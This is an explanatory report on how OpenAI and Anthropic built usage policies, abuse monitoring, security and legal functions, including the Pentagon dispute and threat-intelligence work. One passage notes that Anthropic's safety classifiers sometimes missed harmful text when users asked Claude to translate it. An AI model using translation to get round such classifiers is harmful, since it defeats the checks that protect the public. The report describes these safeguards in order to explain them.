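# How OpenAI and Anthropic built safeguards, security and policy functions from scratch

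## Why two research labs needed corporate departments

OpenAI and Anthropic are San Francisco companies that develop large AI models and sell access to them, mainly through the assistants ChatGPT and Claude and through interfaces for software developers. Each is a standalone lab, meaning a frontier AI developer that is not part of a larger technology firm. Both started as small groups of researchers, without the departments that a company like Google relies on to write rules for users, catch the people who break them, guard its computers, answer lawsuits and deal with governments. The two companies built most of these departments after 2020, often while the products that needed them were already on sale.

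OpenAI and Anthropic both say they exist to develop AI safely, but the new departments could crowd out safety research by drawing on the same limited money and staff. An engineer who is building a spam detector, for example, has less time to study how to keep a future model under human control. On the other hand, a company that can sell its product safely earns money that can help pay for research. Which effect was larger depends on what the new departments do and how the companies came to need them.

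### OpenAI, 2015 to 2026

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) set a goal "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", encouraged its researchers to publish their papers and code, and promised to share any patents with the world. Donors committed $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years. OpenAI had a full-time staff of 60 researchers and engineers, according to an early, undated mission page. An organisation like this has no customers whose use it must monitor, and it has less to protect from theft because it plans to publish most of its work.

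In March 2019 OpenAI's founders set up a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit's control, because they now expected to need billions of dollars for computers and staff. OpenAI (2019) described the structure as "capped-profit". The first investors could earn at most 100 times their money, and anything above the cap went to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, as Fortune (2019) reported. OpenAI LP had around 100 employees in three main areas: capabilities, safety and policy. Security, legal work and customer enforcement were not yet separate areas, though somebody may well have been doing all three. The company had little need for them while it meant to focus "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products".

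That intention lasted fifteen months, until June 11, 2020, when OpenAI opened a private trial of an interface to its language model, GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020). A developer's program sent text to OpenAI's servers and received a continuation. Vanian (2020), in *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product*, called this the lab's first step into the corporate world.

OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the model. The income would help pay for research, safety and policy work. Few organisations could afford to run so large a model themselves. And the company could cut off anyone who misused it, which is impossible once a model is free to download. To do that, OpenAI needed people to decide what counted as harm and to look for it.

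At first OpenAI reviewed each application before it went live, asking how open-ended it was, who would use it and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. By September 2020, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of requests for access (OpenAI, 2020).

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) is a fairly candid account of the next two years. It concedes that OpenAI first thought of GPT-3 as an internal research artifact rather than a production system, and filtered toxic material out of its training data less aggressively than it might have. It also admits that the company was slow to act on some kinds of misuse because no clear policy covered them. OpenAI had prepared for disinformation campaigns by capping the length of the model's outputs, but a pilot study then showed that the caps had little effect on violations. The hundreds of misusers the company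 detected and stopped had a much wider range of purposes, including spamming people about dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies.

By March 2022 OpenAI had also dropped its waiting list, saying it had become better at detecting and responding to misuse. It now relied less on vetting customers beforehand and more on monitoring what they did afterwards. Vetting takes a few reviewers, whose work ends when the application goes live, while monitoring takes software, investigators and a permanent staff.

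OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made corporate departments necessary, because the public could now type whatever they liked straight into the model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025.

OpenAI's corporate structure changed to fit its business. On October 28, 2025, it turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit kept control and held equity that the board's chair, Taylor (2025), valued at about $130 billion in *Built to benefit everyone*. Microsoft received 27% (Fortune, 2025). In June 2026 OpenAI confidentially filed a draft S-1, the registration statement US regulators require before a company sells shares to the public. The company said it had not settled on a date and that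 some of its plans were easier to carry out as a private company (Fortune, *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’*, 2026). By September it had ruled out going public that year, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026).

### Anthropic, 2021 to 2026

Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. *Anthropic*, a profile by Guo, Ao and colleagues for the investment firm Contrary, recounts that Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left in December 2020 and that 14 colleagues eventually followed. Amodei has said they split off because they shared a belief that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that scale alone would not give them good values. The group founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation. Its founders included OpenAI's former vice president of safety and policy and its former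 policy director, so the company had people who had thought about governance from the first day, but that did not give it a department to answer customers' complaints or a regulator's letter.

Anthropic went from laboratory to market faster than OpenAI had. It gave a few partner companies a closed trial of Claude in April 2022, released the model through a limited-access interface in March 2023, and opened a public website with Claude 2 that July. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1, 2026, that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, and it filed the public version on October 26. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes an unusual arrangement in which a trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, will choose a majority of the directors. The shares began trading on November 19, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, the largest on record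 according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

### How large the two companies became

Both companies more than doubled their staff in 2023, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. Growth then sped up. OpenAI had about 4,500 people in March 2026 and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Tetley (2026), citing a Financial Times report. Anthropic had 5,300 at the end of September, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*.

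| Date | OpenAI staff | Anthropic staff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | about 100 | not yet founded | OpenAI |
| Early 2023 | 375 | 85 | Pasricha |
| Late 2023 | 770 | 300 | Pasricha |
| November 2024 | | about 950 | Guo and colleagues |
| March 2026 | about 4,500 | | Tetley |
| September 2026 | | 5,300 | Nolan |

Anthropic's staff grew about sixtyfold in under four years, and OpenAI's twelvefold in a little over three. These figures cover all staff, including salespeople, product engineers and researchers. A team of 50 would have been more than half of Anthropic at the start of 2023, but about 1% of it by September 2026.

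The two companies' customers also differ. In late 2023 OpenAI had roughly 130,000 weekly ChatGPT users for each employee, too many for staff to review each use. Anthropic earns more from businesses. In *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, Fried (2026) counted nearly 2,000 customers paying at least $1 million a year, and half of the Fortune 500 paying $100,000. Clients of that size send security questionnaires and contracts, which require different staff than a teenager's misuse of a chatbot does.

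### What the departments do

The labs needed rules once people outside the company were using their models. A usage policy is the published set of rules on what customers may do with a model, and abuse monitoring checks whether they comply. Classifiers do much of this monitoring. They are models that label text or activity as allowed or suspect, so that the company can block suspect cases or send them to a reviewer. Investigators handle organised abuse and try to establish who is behind it and what methods they use, which the industry calls threat intelligence. Technology companies have long called all of this trust and safety. AI companies also use the term safeguards for the rules, classifiers, monitoring and enforcement that limit misuse of a deployed model. Anthropic's team for this work is called Safeguards.

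Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found were breaking its policies or terms. Fried reported that some outside experts believe much of this revenue came from distillation, in which somebody queries a model a huge number of times to train another. If they are right, abuse monitoring protects Anthropic's business as well as the public.

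Security became pressing when the models became worth stealing. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers set during training, has the model without having paid to train it. An organisation that rents out access to its models, rather than publishing them, has to keep the weights secret while storing them on machines that constantly answer requests from the public. It has to protect those machines from spies, criminals and its own employees.

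Any company that signs contracts needs lawyers, but lawsuits and an approaching share sale turned a few legal advisers into a department. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued to remove Altman and reverse the company's conversion to a for-profit business. The case went to a federal jury, and OpenAI won in May 2026 because Musk had filed too late. Anthropic's S-1 has about 94 pages of warnings to investors, by Nolan's count, including one about a legal fight with the US Department of War.

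Government affairs is the work of representing a company before lawmakers and agencies. It differs from the "policy" that OpenAI listed among its areas in 2019, which meant ensuring that AI systems had appropriate governance. A policy researcher can recommend a rule that would hurt their employer, whereas a lobbyist's job is to get the employer's position heard. The labs needed government affairs staff once governments began to consider rules for AI, and the stakes have risen since. In June 2026, Altman visited Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants the public to own half of companies such as OpenAI.

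A division of Google or Microsoft can draw on departments its parent already has. Google had been fighting spam in search and email, and moderating videos on YouTube, for well over a decade before it sold a chatbot. Microsoft went through a federal antitrust case in the late 1990s and has employed many lawyers and lobbyists ever since. Both companies also rent out computing to other companies, which requires large security teams. A division launching an AI model still has to write new rules and train new classifiers, since staff who remove videos do not automatically know how to handle a model that writes malware. But the reviewers, on-call engineers, outside law firms and Washington office are already in place, and the parent pays for them out of other income. OpenAI's ties to Microsoft gave it capital, but it remained a separate company responsible for its own customers.

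### Where frontier safety research begins

Frontier safety research is research on keeping highly capable AI systems aligned, understood and under human oversight. Its researchers ask whether a more capable model would pursue goals that its makers did not intend, and how anyone could tell, whereas a safeguards team looks at what particular customers are doing with the current model. In February 2026, Guo and colleagues listed four research teams at Anthropic: Interpretability (which studies the inner workings of models), Alignment, Societal Impacts, and the Frontier Red Team (which tests models for dangerous abilities). Interpretability and Alignment clearly fit the definition of frontier safety research, but Societal Impacts fits it less well.

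In practice, this research is hard to separate from the work of the new departments. By 2022 OpenAI's staff had built classifiers to enforce its content policy by detecting erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm in what customers generated. They then ran the same classifiers over the training data for future models and removed what the classifiers flagged. Using the classifiers to shape a model's behaviour in training raised research problems. The staff noted that the categories are hard to define and that filtering can itself introduce harmful biases. Research also fed into products. OpenAI's InstructGPT models, which it had trained to follow a user's intentions, came out of work on long-term alignment, and developers overwhelmingly preferred them to the original GPT-3.

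Security also blurs the line, because both companies have written it into their safety policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, bases the safeguards and security a model requires on its capabilities. Researchers test a new model for dangerous abilities, such as substantially helping someone who is trying to make a biological weapon. If the model reaches a threshold, or if the company cannot rule out that it has, stricter protections apply. Anthropic first activated one such set of protections, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, as a precaution and without having established that the model had crossed the threshold. ASL-3 includes deployment safeguards, chiefly classifiers against weapons-related requests, and security measures to protect the model's weights from theft.

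OpenAI's counterpart is the Preparedness Framework, dating from December 2023. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI rates models on their biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. A model rated "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" also needs them during development.

Under either policy, the security team may have to hire because of what researchers find. An engineer hired to secure the servers protects a trade secret, as any company would, but also fulfills a commitment that exists only because of concern about dangerous AI. The company has some freedom to choose whether to count that engineer's salary as safety spending or as an ordinary business cost.

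## How usage policies were written and changed

The new departments had to write the rules first, because without them reviewers and classifiers would have nothing to enforce. Staff list the harms that a model could plausibly contribute to, draft a rule against each one, and ask outside experts to help find gaps. The published rules are too general to apply, so staff also turn them into instructions for the people who review conversations and into targets for training the model. They revise the rules when customers do something that nobody foresaw.

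### From a list of harms to a rule

*Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how Anthropic's Safeguards team assesses harms when it writes usage policies, using what it calls the Unified Harm Framework. The framework covers five kinds of harm that Claude could be used to cause: physical, psychological, economic, societal, and harm to individual autonomy. Staff also consider how likely the misuse is and how widespread it could be. A single phishing email, for example, does little harm, most of it economic, but the request is more serious if one customer makes it a hundred thousand times. The framework is closer to a checklist, since Anthropic does not treat it as a formal grading system, and two people could apply it honestly and still want different rules.

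In policy vulnerability testing, outside specialists in subjects such as terrorism, child safety and mental health tell the team what worries them. The team then gives the model difficult prompts on those subjects and compares its answers with the policy. Before the 2024 US election, Anthropic did this with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, to find out when Claude might give voters outdated information. A model learns from text collected up to some date, so it can confidently give a deadline that has since changed. Anthropic responded by adding a banner on Claude.ai that pointed people with election questions to sources such as TurboVote, a voter information service. A new prohibition would not have helped, because asking about a deadline doesn't break any rule. The banner was a sensible fix for Anthropic's own website, though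 it would not have reached people using Claude through another company's app. In July 2026, Anthropic's Transparency Hub still listed this kind of testing among the company's methods (Anthropic, 2026).

A reviewer needs finer distinctions than "be careful with medical advice". Under Anthropic's current *Usage Policy*, for example, interpreting one person's symptoms is a high-risk use, but explaining how a treatment works is not. An insurer may let Claude pay a claim without human review, because the decision is wholly favourable to the customer, but a qualified person must review a refusal.

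Safeguards staff work with the fine-tuning teams, who shape a model's behaviour in the later stages of training, to build the rules into the model itself. If tests turn up harmful answers, those teams can adjust the reward models, which score the model's answers during training, or the system prompt, a standing set of instructions. Staff often want a subtler response than refusal. For example, Anthropic worked with ThroughLine, a crisis-support organisation, so that Claude would respond sensibly to people talking about self-harm instead of simply ending the conversation. Before a release, staff test the new model on clear violations, ambiguous cases and long conversations. Other Claude models grade the answers, and people check the grades.

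These tests sometimes change the product as well. Before Anthropic launched a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, its staff concluded that the tool could help people produce and distribute spam. They built new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts. Even a short rule can therefore occupy policy writers, outside specialists, engineers and the people who train the models, whose skills are also needed for safety research.

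### OpenAI: from approving products to general rules

OpenAI's first rules were for developers seeking approval to launch GPT-3 applications. Its staff approved each application before launch and had to decide which kinds of product were acceptable. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) starts in February 2021 with a clarification that developers could not build generators of tweets or Instagram posts. Two weeks later OpenAI added detailed case-by-case requirements, and in August it added material on code generation. By November 2021 the document listed uses that OpenAI almost always approved and uses that it disallowed, and it had a new section on content.

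OpenAI ended this system in stages during 2022. In June it sorted applications into categories, each with its own requirements. From October 25, developers who complied with the policies no longer had to wait for approval after submitting an application. On November 9 the company stopped requiring them to register applications and said it would look for violations using both automated and manual methods. ChatGPT came out later that month. In February 2023 OpenAI merged its separate rules on use cases and content into one policy.

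In January 2024 OpenAI removed its explicit ban on military use. In its changelog entry for January 10, the company said only that the policy was clearer and had more guidance for particular services. The entry left out the most consequential edit, so other entries may be incomplete too.

OpenAI's latest revision took effect on November 20, 2026. *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) presents it largely as clarification, but some of the new wording is broader. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) prohibited automating "high-stakes decisions" in sensitive areas without human review. The prohibition now covers high-stakes actions, including transactions and submissions, which suits models that can fill in and submit forms. OpenAI stopped requiring advance approval from ordinary developers in 2022, but it now requires approval from some of the customers who could do the most damage: those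 using its services for national security, intelligence or law enforcement, and platforms that resell direct access to its models.

OpenAI also expanded its rules against using its models to train competing ones. The rules cover training data, labels, rankings and the selection of examples. The company's stated reason is that such training can transfer a model's capabilities without its safeguards.

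### Anthropic: from the Acceptable Use Policy to the Usage Policy

Anthropic originally called its rules the Acceptable Use Policy. The version that took effect on June 6, 2024 had the title *Usage Policy* (2024), and Anthropic explained the change in *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy*. Anthropic organised that version by who could use its products and for what purposes, starting with Universal Usage Standards that applied to everyone.

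The next large revision followed changes in the product. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), effective that September, covered cybersecurity and agents, which are models that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Claude Code, for example, writes and runs software. Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* reported that Anthropic added a section on agents and prohibited maliciously compromising computers, networks and infrastructure.

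ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies, dates the current version of Anthropic's policy to November 12, 2026, eight days before OpenAI's. The policy keeps the universal standards and adds requirements for high-risk uses, such as legal advice, lending and hiring. In these uses, a qualified person must review the model's recommendation, and the person affected must know that AI produced it. The policy also covers equipment that could injure someone. If Claude controls it, a person must be able to stop the equipment at any time, and the limits on its speed or force must not depend on the model's output.

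### Weapons, surveillance and elections

The two current policies overlap a good deal, but they differ in places that would matter to a customer.

| Matter | OpenAI prohibits | Anthropic prohibits |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Developing, procuring or using weapons, including conventional ones | Designing, making or testing weapons; writing targeting or fire-control software; arming drones; illegal sales and purchases |
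| Surveillance | Facial recognition databases without consent; real-time biometric identification in public; unauthorised monitoring of individuals | Tracking people without their consent; predictive policing; battlefield management; building tools for prohibited surveillance |
| Elections | Political campaigning, lobbying and election interference | False election information; impersonating candidates; mass messages to voters that hide their automated origin; deceptive voter suppression |

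OpenAI's wording on elections is broader than Anthropic's. It prohibits campaigning, which would include helping a candidate's assistant write an honest leaflet, while Anthropic's rules mostly cover deception and disruption. Anthropic is stricter about policing. It prohibits using Claude to make or even suggest decisions about whom to investigate, arrest or sentence. OpenAI permits some law enforcement uses if it has approved them and a human reviews high-stakes actions.

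Both companies grant exceptions to their usage policies at their own discretion. OpenAI may exempt particular partners after considering who they are, what they want to do and what safeguards they have. Each exemption covers only that partner and use. Even with an exemption, national security customers must keep human judgment over the use of force and may not conduct mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic can write different restrictions into contracts with certain government customers if it judges that the remaining protections are adequate. It also lets cybersecurity and life-science professionals apply for access with adjusted safeguards.

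### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic had already made a large exception to its usage policy for the American military before their dispute. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Department's version of the policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

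These limits existed only as written terms. Anthropic could not see or block the Department's prompts, so it probably would not have known if somebody broke the terms.

In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. He offered to help the Department move to another supplier if it could not accept the prohibitions.

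Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei on February 24, 2026, and gave him three days. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that allows the government to exclude a supplier on national security grounds, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats seem inconsistent, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

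Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. A formal designation followed in early March. Hegseth had invoked two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) noted in its appeal brief, so the company had to litigate in two courts.

The government's case rested largely on a memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department. Michael wrote that Anthropic could change Claude's guardrails and weights. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, and said this raised the question of whether the company would disable its software. In May, government lawyers similarly warned that Anthropic might shut off its software because of the company's "ideological" views, according to Axios'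 *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

The America First Policy Institute stated the principle better than the memo did. It argued that a company may decline the government's business, but should not become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". This argument has some merit, because armed forces that have planned around one model cannot easily replace it during a war, and voters cannot remove Anthropic's directors. But Anthropic had stated its limits in the contract, and the Department was free to buy from another company.

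On August 27 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The judge found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Department had deployed it. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's remaining claim, that the Department could not trust Anthropic, was based largely on the company's public criticism. The judge held that punishing Anthropic for that criticism violated the First Amendment. The judge also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on March 4, the day after the designation, to say that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing.

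Unlike the California court, a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled against Anthropic on September 25, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion in detail. The California case concerned a law about an "adversary" who might sabotage a system. The law before the D.C. Circuit, passed in 2018, covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to deny its function, and the majority held that good intentions were no defence. Anthropic pointed out that it had no back door into deployed models. The majority replied that the company shapes each new version in training and that the Department cannot keep using old versions indefinitely. The same is true of every company that supplies AI models, so this is a weak reason for singling out Anthropic.

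The rulings differ more on the facts than on the law. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with how the California court read the narrower statute. But the California judge found that the government was retaliating against a critic, while the D.C. Circuit majority found that it was excluding a supplier who had refused an essential contract term. The September ruling matters more to the Department in practice because it leaves one designation in force.

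Anthropic kept its two rules and lost the Department as a customer. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break, and Amodei dismissed the protections in it as "safety theater" in a leaked memo. OpenAI's published policy now addresses the same two subjects as Anthropic's rules, but it does not settle what a particular contract allows. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

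A very good model still gives a lab some bargaining power. In April, while the government was defending the blacklisting in court, officials were discussing with Anthropic how to use its new model, Mythos. According to news reports, the National Security Agency had begun deploying it.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves other contractors unsure what counts as a risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary in key parts of its reasoning when Congress had described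 the threats it had in mind. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because the court had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

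## How abuse is detected, investigated and acted on

Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude, so it had to trust the Pentagon to follow its two remaining rules. OpenAI and Anthropic can check whether most other customers follow their rules. Software screens the messages, staff read a small share of what it flags, and investigators look into the few cases that seem organised or dangerous. Depending on what they find, the user may get a warning, lose the account or be contacted by the police.

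### Automated screening

Screening starts with what people send to a model and what it sends back. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes checking text, images and audio in real time, partly with blocklists from outside partners. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) adds classifiers, reasoning models and hash-matching to the list of tools.

Hash-matching is the simplest of these methods. Software computes a short code, or hash, from an uploaded image and compares it with the hashes of known images of child sexual abuse. A match needs almost no judgment. But this method can't detect new images, so the company also needs classifiers that can recognise them.

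Todor Markov and colleagues at OpenAI explained how to build a text classifier of this sort in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022). Their classifier was a small language model that scored each piece of text for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Users then chose a cut-off score for flagging text. A lower cut-off catches more violations but also flags more innocent people.

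Markov and colleagues' main difficulty in building OpenAI's classifier for harmful text was finding examples to train it on. Violations are rare in ordinary traffic, so people who label a random sample spend nearly all their time on harmless text. The team used the model to select messages that it scored as likely violations or classified with low confidence. People labelled those messages, and the team retrained the model on the results and repeated the process. OpenAI offered the classifier free to developers in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out.

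A classifier like this learns a fixed set of categories in training, so if the policy team changes a rule, somebody has to label new examples and retrain the model. In August 2023 OpenAI proposed avoiding this by using GPT-4 as a moderator. Staff gave GPT-4 the written policy and had it label examples that experts had already labelled. When its labels differed from the experts', staff asked it to explain its answer. This often exposed an ambiguous phrase in the policy, which staff then rewrote. OpenAI said this could cut the time for a policy revision from months to hours. GPT-4 did about as well as lightly trained moderators but worse than experienced ones.

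OpenAI has since released a model for this purpose, gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) provides safety policies for teenagers that developers can paste into the model as instructions. This is useful for a small developer with no labelled data. Running a large model on every message is expensive for a company with hundreds of millions of users, so it may use the large model to label examples and then train a small one on them.

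Anthropic uses specially trained versions of Claude as classifiers. According to its 2025 account of its safeguards, a classifier that detects a likely violation can trigger extra instructions that steer Claude's answer, or it can stop the answer. Running the classifiers takes computing power, and a slow one would delay answers for every customer.

Screening messages one at a time can miss many harmful projects because they consist of individually harmless requests. Asking when a school day ends is normal, but it is more concerning if the same person spent the previous evening asking about guns. A classifier that is given only the latest message can't distinguish between these cases.

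### From messages to accounts

Both companies therefore track accounts as well as messages. Anthropic described its early system in 2023, in reply to a British government request that leading AI companies publish their safety practices. *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* describes a team dedicated to enforcing Anthropic's policies, at a time when the company was still building the tools and hiring the people. The team counted violations by each user and customer. When the count passed a threshold, the system acted automatically or queued the account for human review. Staff also audited the classifiers to check that they sorted harmful content correctly.

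Thresholds for suspending accounts are hard to set. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one innocent conversation in 200. Someone with 1,000 conversations a year will collect about five false flags, so a rule that suspends people after three would punish heavy users who had done nothing wrong. The company could use the proportion of flagged conversations instead, but then a heavy user could hide one serious request among hundreds of ordinary ones. Errors also cluster around certain users. A crime novelist, for example, will set off a violence classifier much more often than an accountant will. A sensible system has to weigh how serious each flag is, which usually takes a person or a fairly capable model.

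OpenAI has also given ChatGPT safety summaries, short notes that carry context about warning signs from one conversation into later ones. OpenAI reported that with these notes, GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, did 52% better at responding safely in cases involving harm to others and 39% better in cases involving suicide and self-harm. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score is a little worrying because a mistaken note could affect how ChatGPT treats somebody for weeks.

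### Looking for patterns nobody expected

Classifiers and account flags find only the harms that someone has set them up to detect. OpenAI discovered this when some users became delusional or suicidal during long conversations with ChatGPT. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Nobody was yet searching for signs of psychological distress, so the company did not see how common these conversations were.

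Anthropic built a system called Clio partly to detect abuse, and described it in December 2024. Clio uses Claude to summarise each conversation in a large sample, leaving out names and other private details. Software then groups similar summaries, and Claude writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or users, and Claude checks the remaining descriptions for anything that could identify a person. Analysts can browse the resulting topics and see, for instance, that many people are asking for help with the same odd task, without reading their conversations.

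When Anthropic's researchers tested Clio on artificial conversations whose topics they already knew, it recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Clio also found a network of accounts that were using similar prompts to produce search engine spam. None of the individual conversations obviously broke the rules, and the classifiers had missed them.

The researchers also used Clio to find the classifiers' mistakes. Some people had been wrongly flagged for asking for résumé advice, apparently because résumés contain a lot of personal information. Dungeons & Dragons players had been flagged when they needed combat statistics for monsters. But the classifiers sometimes missed harmful text when a user asked Claude to translate it.

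Clio is poor at catching a lone user with an unusual, dangerous plan because its privacy rule discards small groups. When Anthropic uses Clio for enforcement, a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts, which makes it more useful but less private.

Clio originated in Anthropic's Societal Impacts team. The company has used it to catch spammers and to publish studies of how people use AI, so it too could count as either enforcement or research.

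### Human review

A person reviews a flag when the software cannot resolve it. At OpenAI, reviewers see the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and relevant behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, decide the user has broken the rules, or escalate the case for closer review. OpenAI limits the user information they can see and requires them to work in secure systems.

There are few of these reviewers. OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* that a "small team" reviews conversations in which someone seems to be planning to hurt others. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that could not keep up with the disturbing material among millions of messages.

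A calculation with invented numbers shows why they would struggle. Suppose customers have 10 million conversations, of which 1,000 break the rules. A very good classifier catches 99% of the violations and wrongly flags only 0.5% of everything else. It flags 990 conversations correctly and about 50,000 wrongly. Reviewers therefore receive about 51,000 flags, of which only about 2% are real. If each flag takes three minutes to review, the team needs about 2,550 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person.

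Now suppose the company adds a second filter that keeps 95% of the true flags and only 2% of the false ones. This filter might be a larger model that reads the whole conversation.

| Stage (illustrative) | Real violations | False alarms | Share that is real | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first classifier | 990 | about 50,000 | about 2% | about 2,550 hours |
| After the second filter | about 940 | about 1,000 | about 48% | about 97 hours |

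The work shrinks to about two and a half weeks for one person, but nobody will review about 60 of the 1,000 violations, because the classifier missed ten and the filter discarded 50. Most of those will be trivial, but one might be serious.

The calculation also suggests that engineers should focus on reducing the first classifier's false alarms. Improving it to catch 99.9% of violations would give reviewers nine more real cases. Cutting its false alarm rate from 0.5% to 0.05% would reduce review time from 2,550 hours to about 300, even without a second filter. The effect is so large because innocent conversations outnumber violating ones by about 10,000 to one.

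Real filters will probably do worse than this one. The false alarms that reach the second filter are conversations the first classifier has already misclassified, so they are harder than average to classify correctly. Three minutes is also a short time to review a conversation with hundreds of messages, or one in a language the reviewer does not speak.

The second filter saves reviewers about 2,450 hours, but an engineer who knows machine learning has to build and maintain it, and such engineers are scarcer than reviewers.

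Some people read ChatGPT conversations for reasons unrelated to enforcement. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) used leaked documents to show that people were reading users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models, and that the prompts could include sensitive personal information. A stranger may therefore read an innocent conversation even if the classifiers never flagged it.

### Investigating organised groups

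Reviewers judge one account at a time, but a government agency or a gang of fraudsters may use dozens. Both companies therefore have investigators who look for connections between accounts.

At Anthropic this is the job of the Threat Intelligence team, which works with the rest of Safeguards. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* sets out its work in five main steps:

1. **Detect.** Leads come from detection software, the enforcement team, outside intelligence partners and public information.
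2. **Investigate.** The team reviews the activity to establish what somebody was doing and how.
3. **Attribute.** Where the evidence allows, it identifies who was responsible.
4. **Disrupt.** It bans the accounts.
5. **Strengthen.** It uses what it has learned to improve classifiers, policies and products.

The team may then share its findings with governments, other companies and the public. Identifying who is behind an account is the step most likely to fail, because a careful spy uses a false name and someone else's internet connection. The company can ban an account without knowing who owns it, but then it has little to share.

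Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They include hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud and attempts at biological misuse. Some of the surveillance cases involved surprisingly few people. In Mali, a single consultant to the national security authorities used Claude to build a system that collected data from mobile phone operators and compiled dossiers on people. A Chinese religious affairs office replaced many teams of analysts with one office and an AI assistant, which together produced thousands of investigations a month. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) also describes an Iranian group that used Claude to build a malicious browser extension to collect people's identities from social networks.

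OpenAI publishes similar reports. *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes how the company banned accounts apparently linked to Chinese government entities that had used ChatGPT to plan surveillance and profile critics. In February 2026, OpenAI reported banning an account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement, whose activity revealed a large and well-funded plan for covert influence operations. According to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026), the same report covered a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister and scammers who posed as a dating agency, law firms and American officials.

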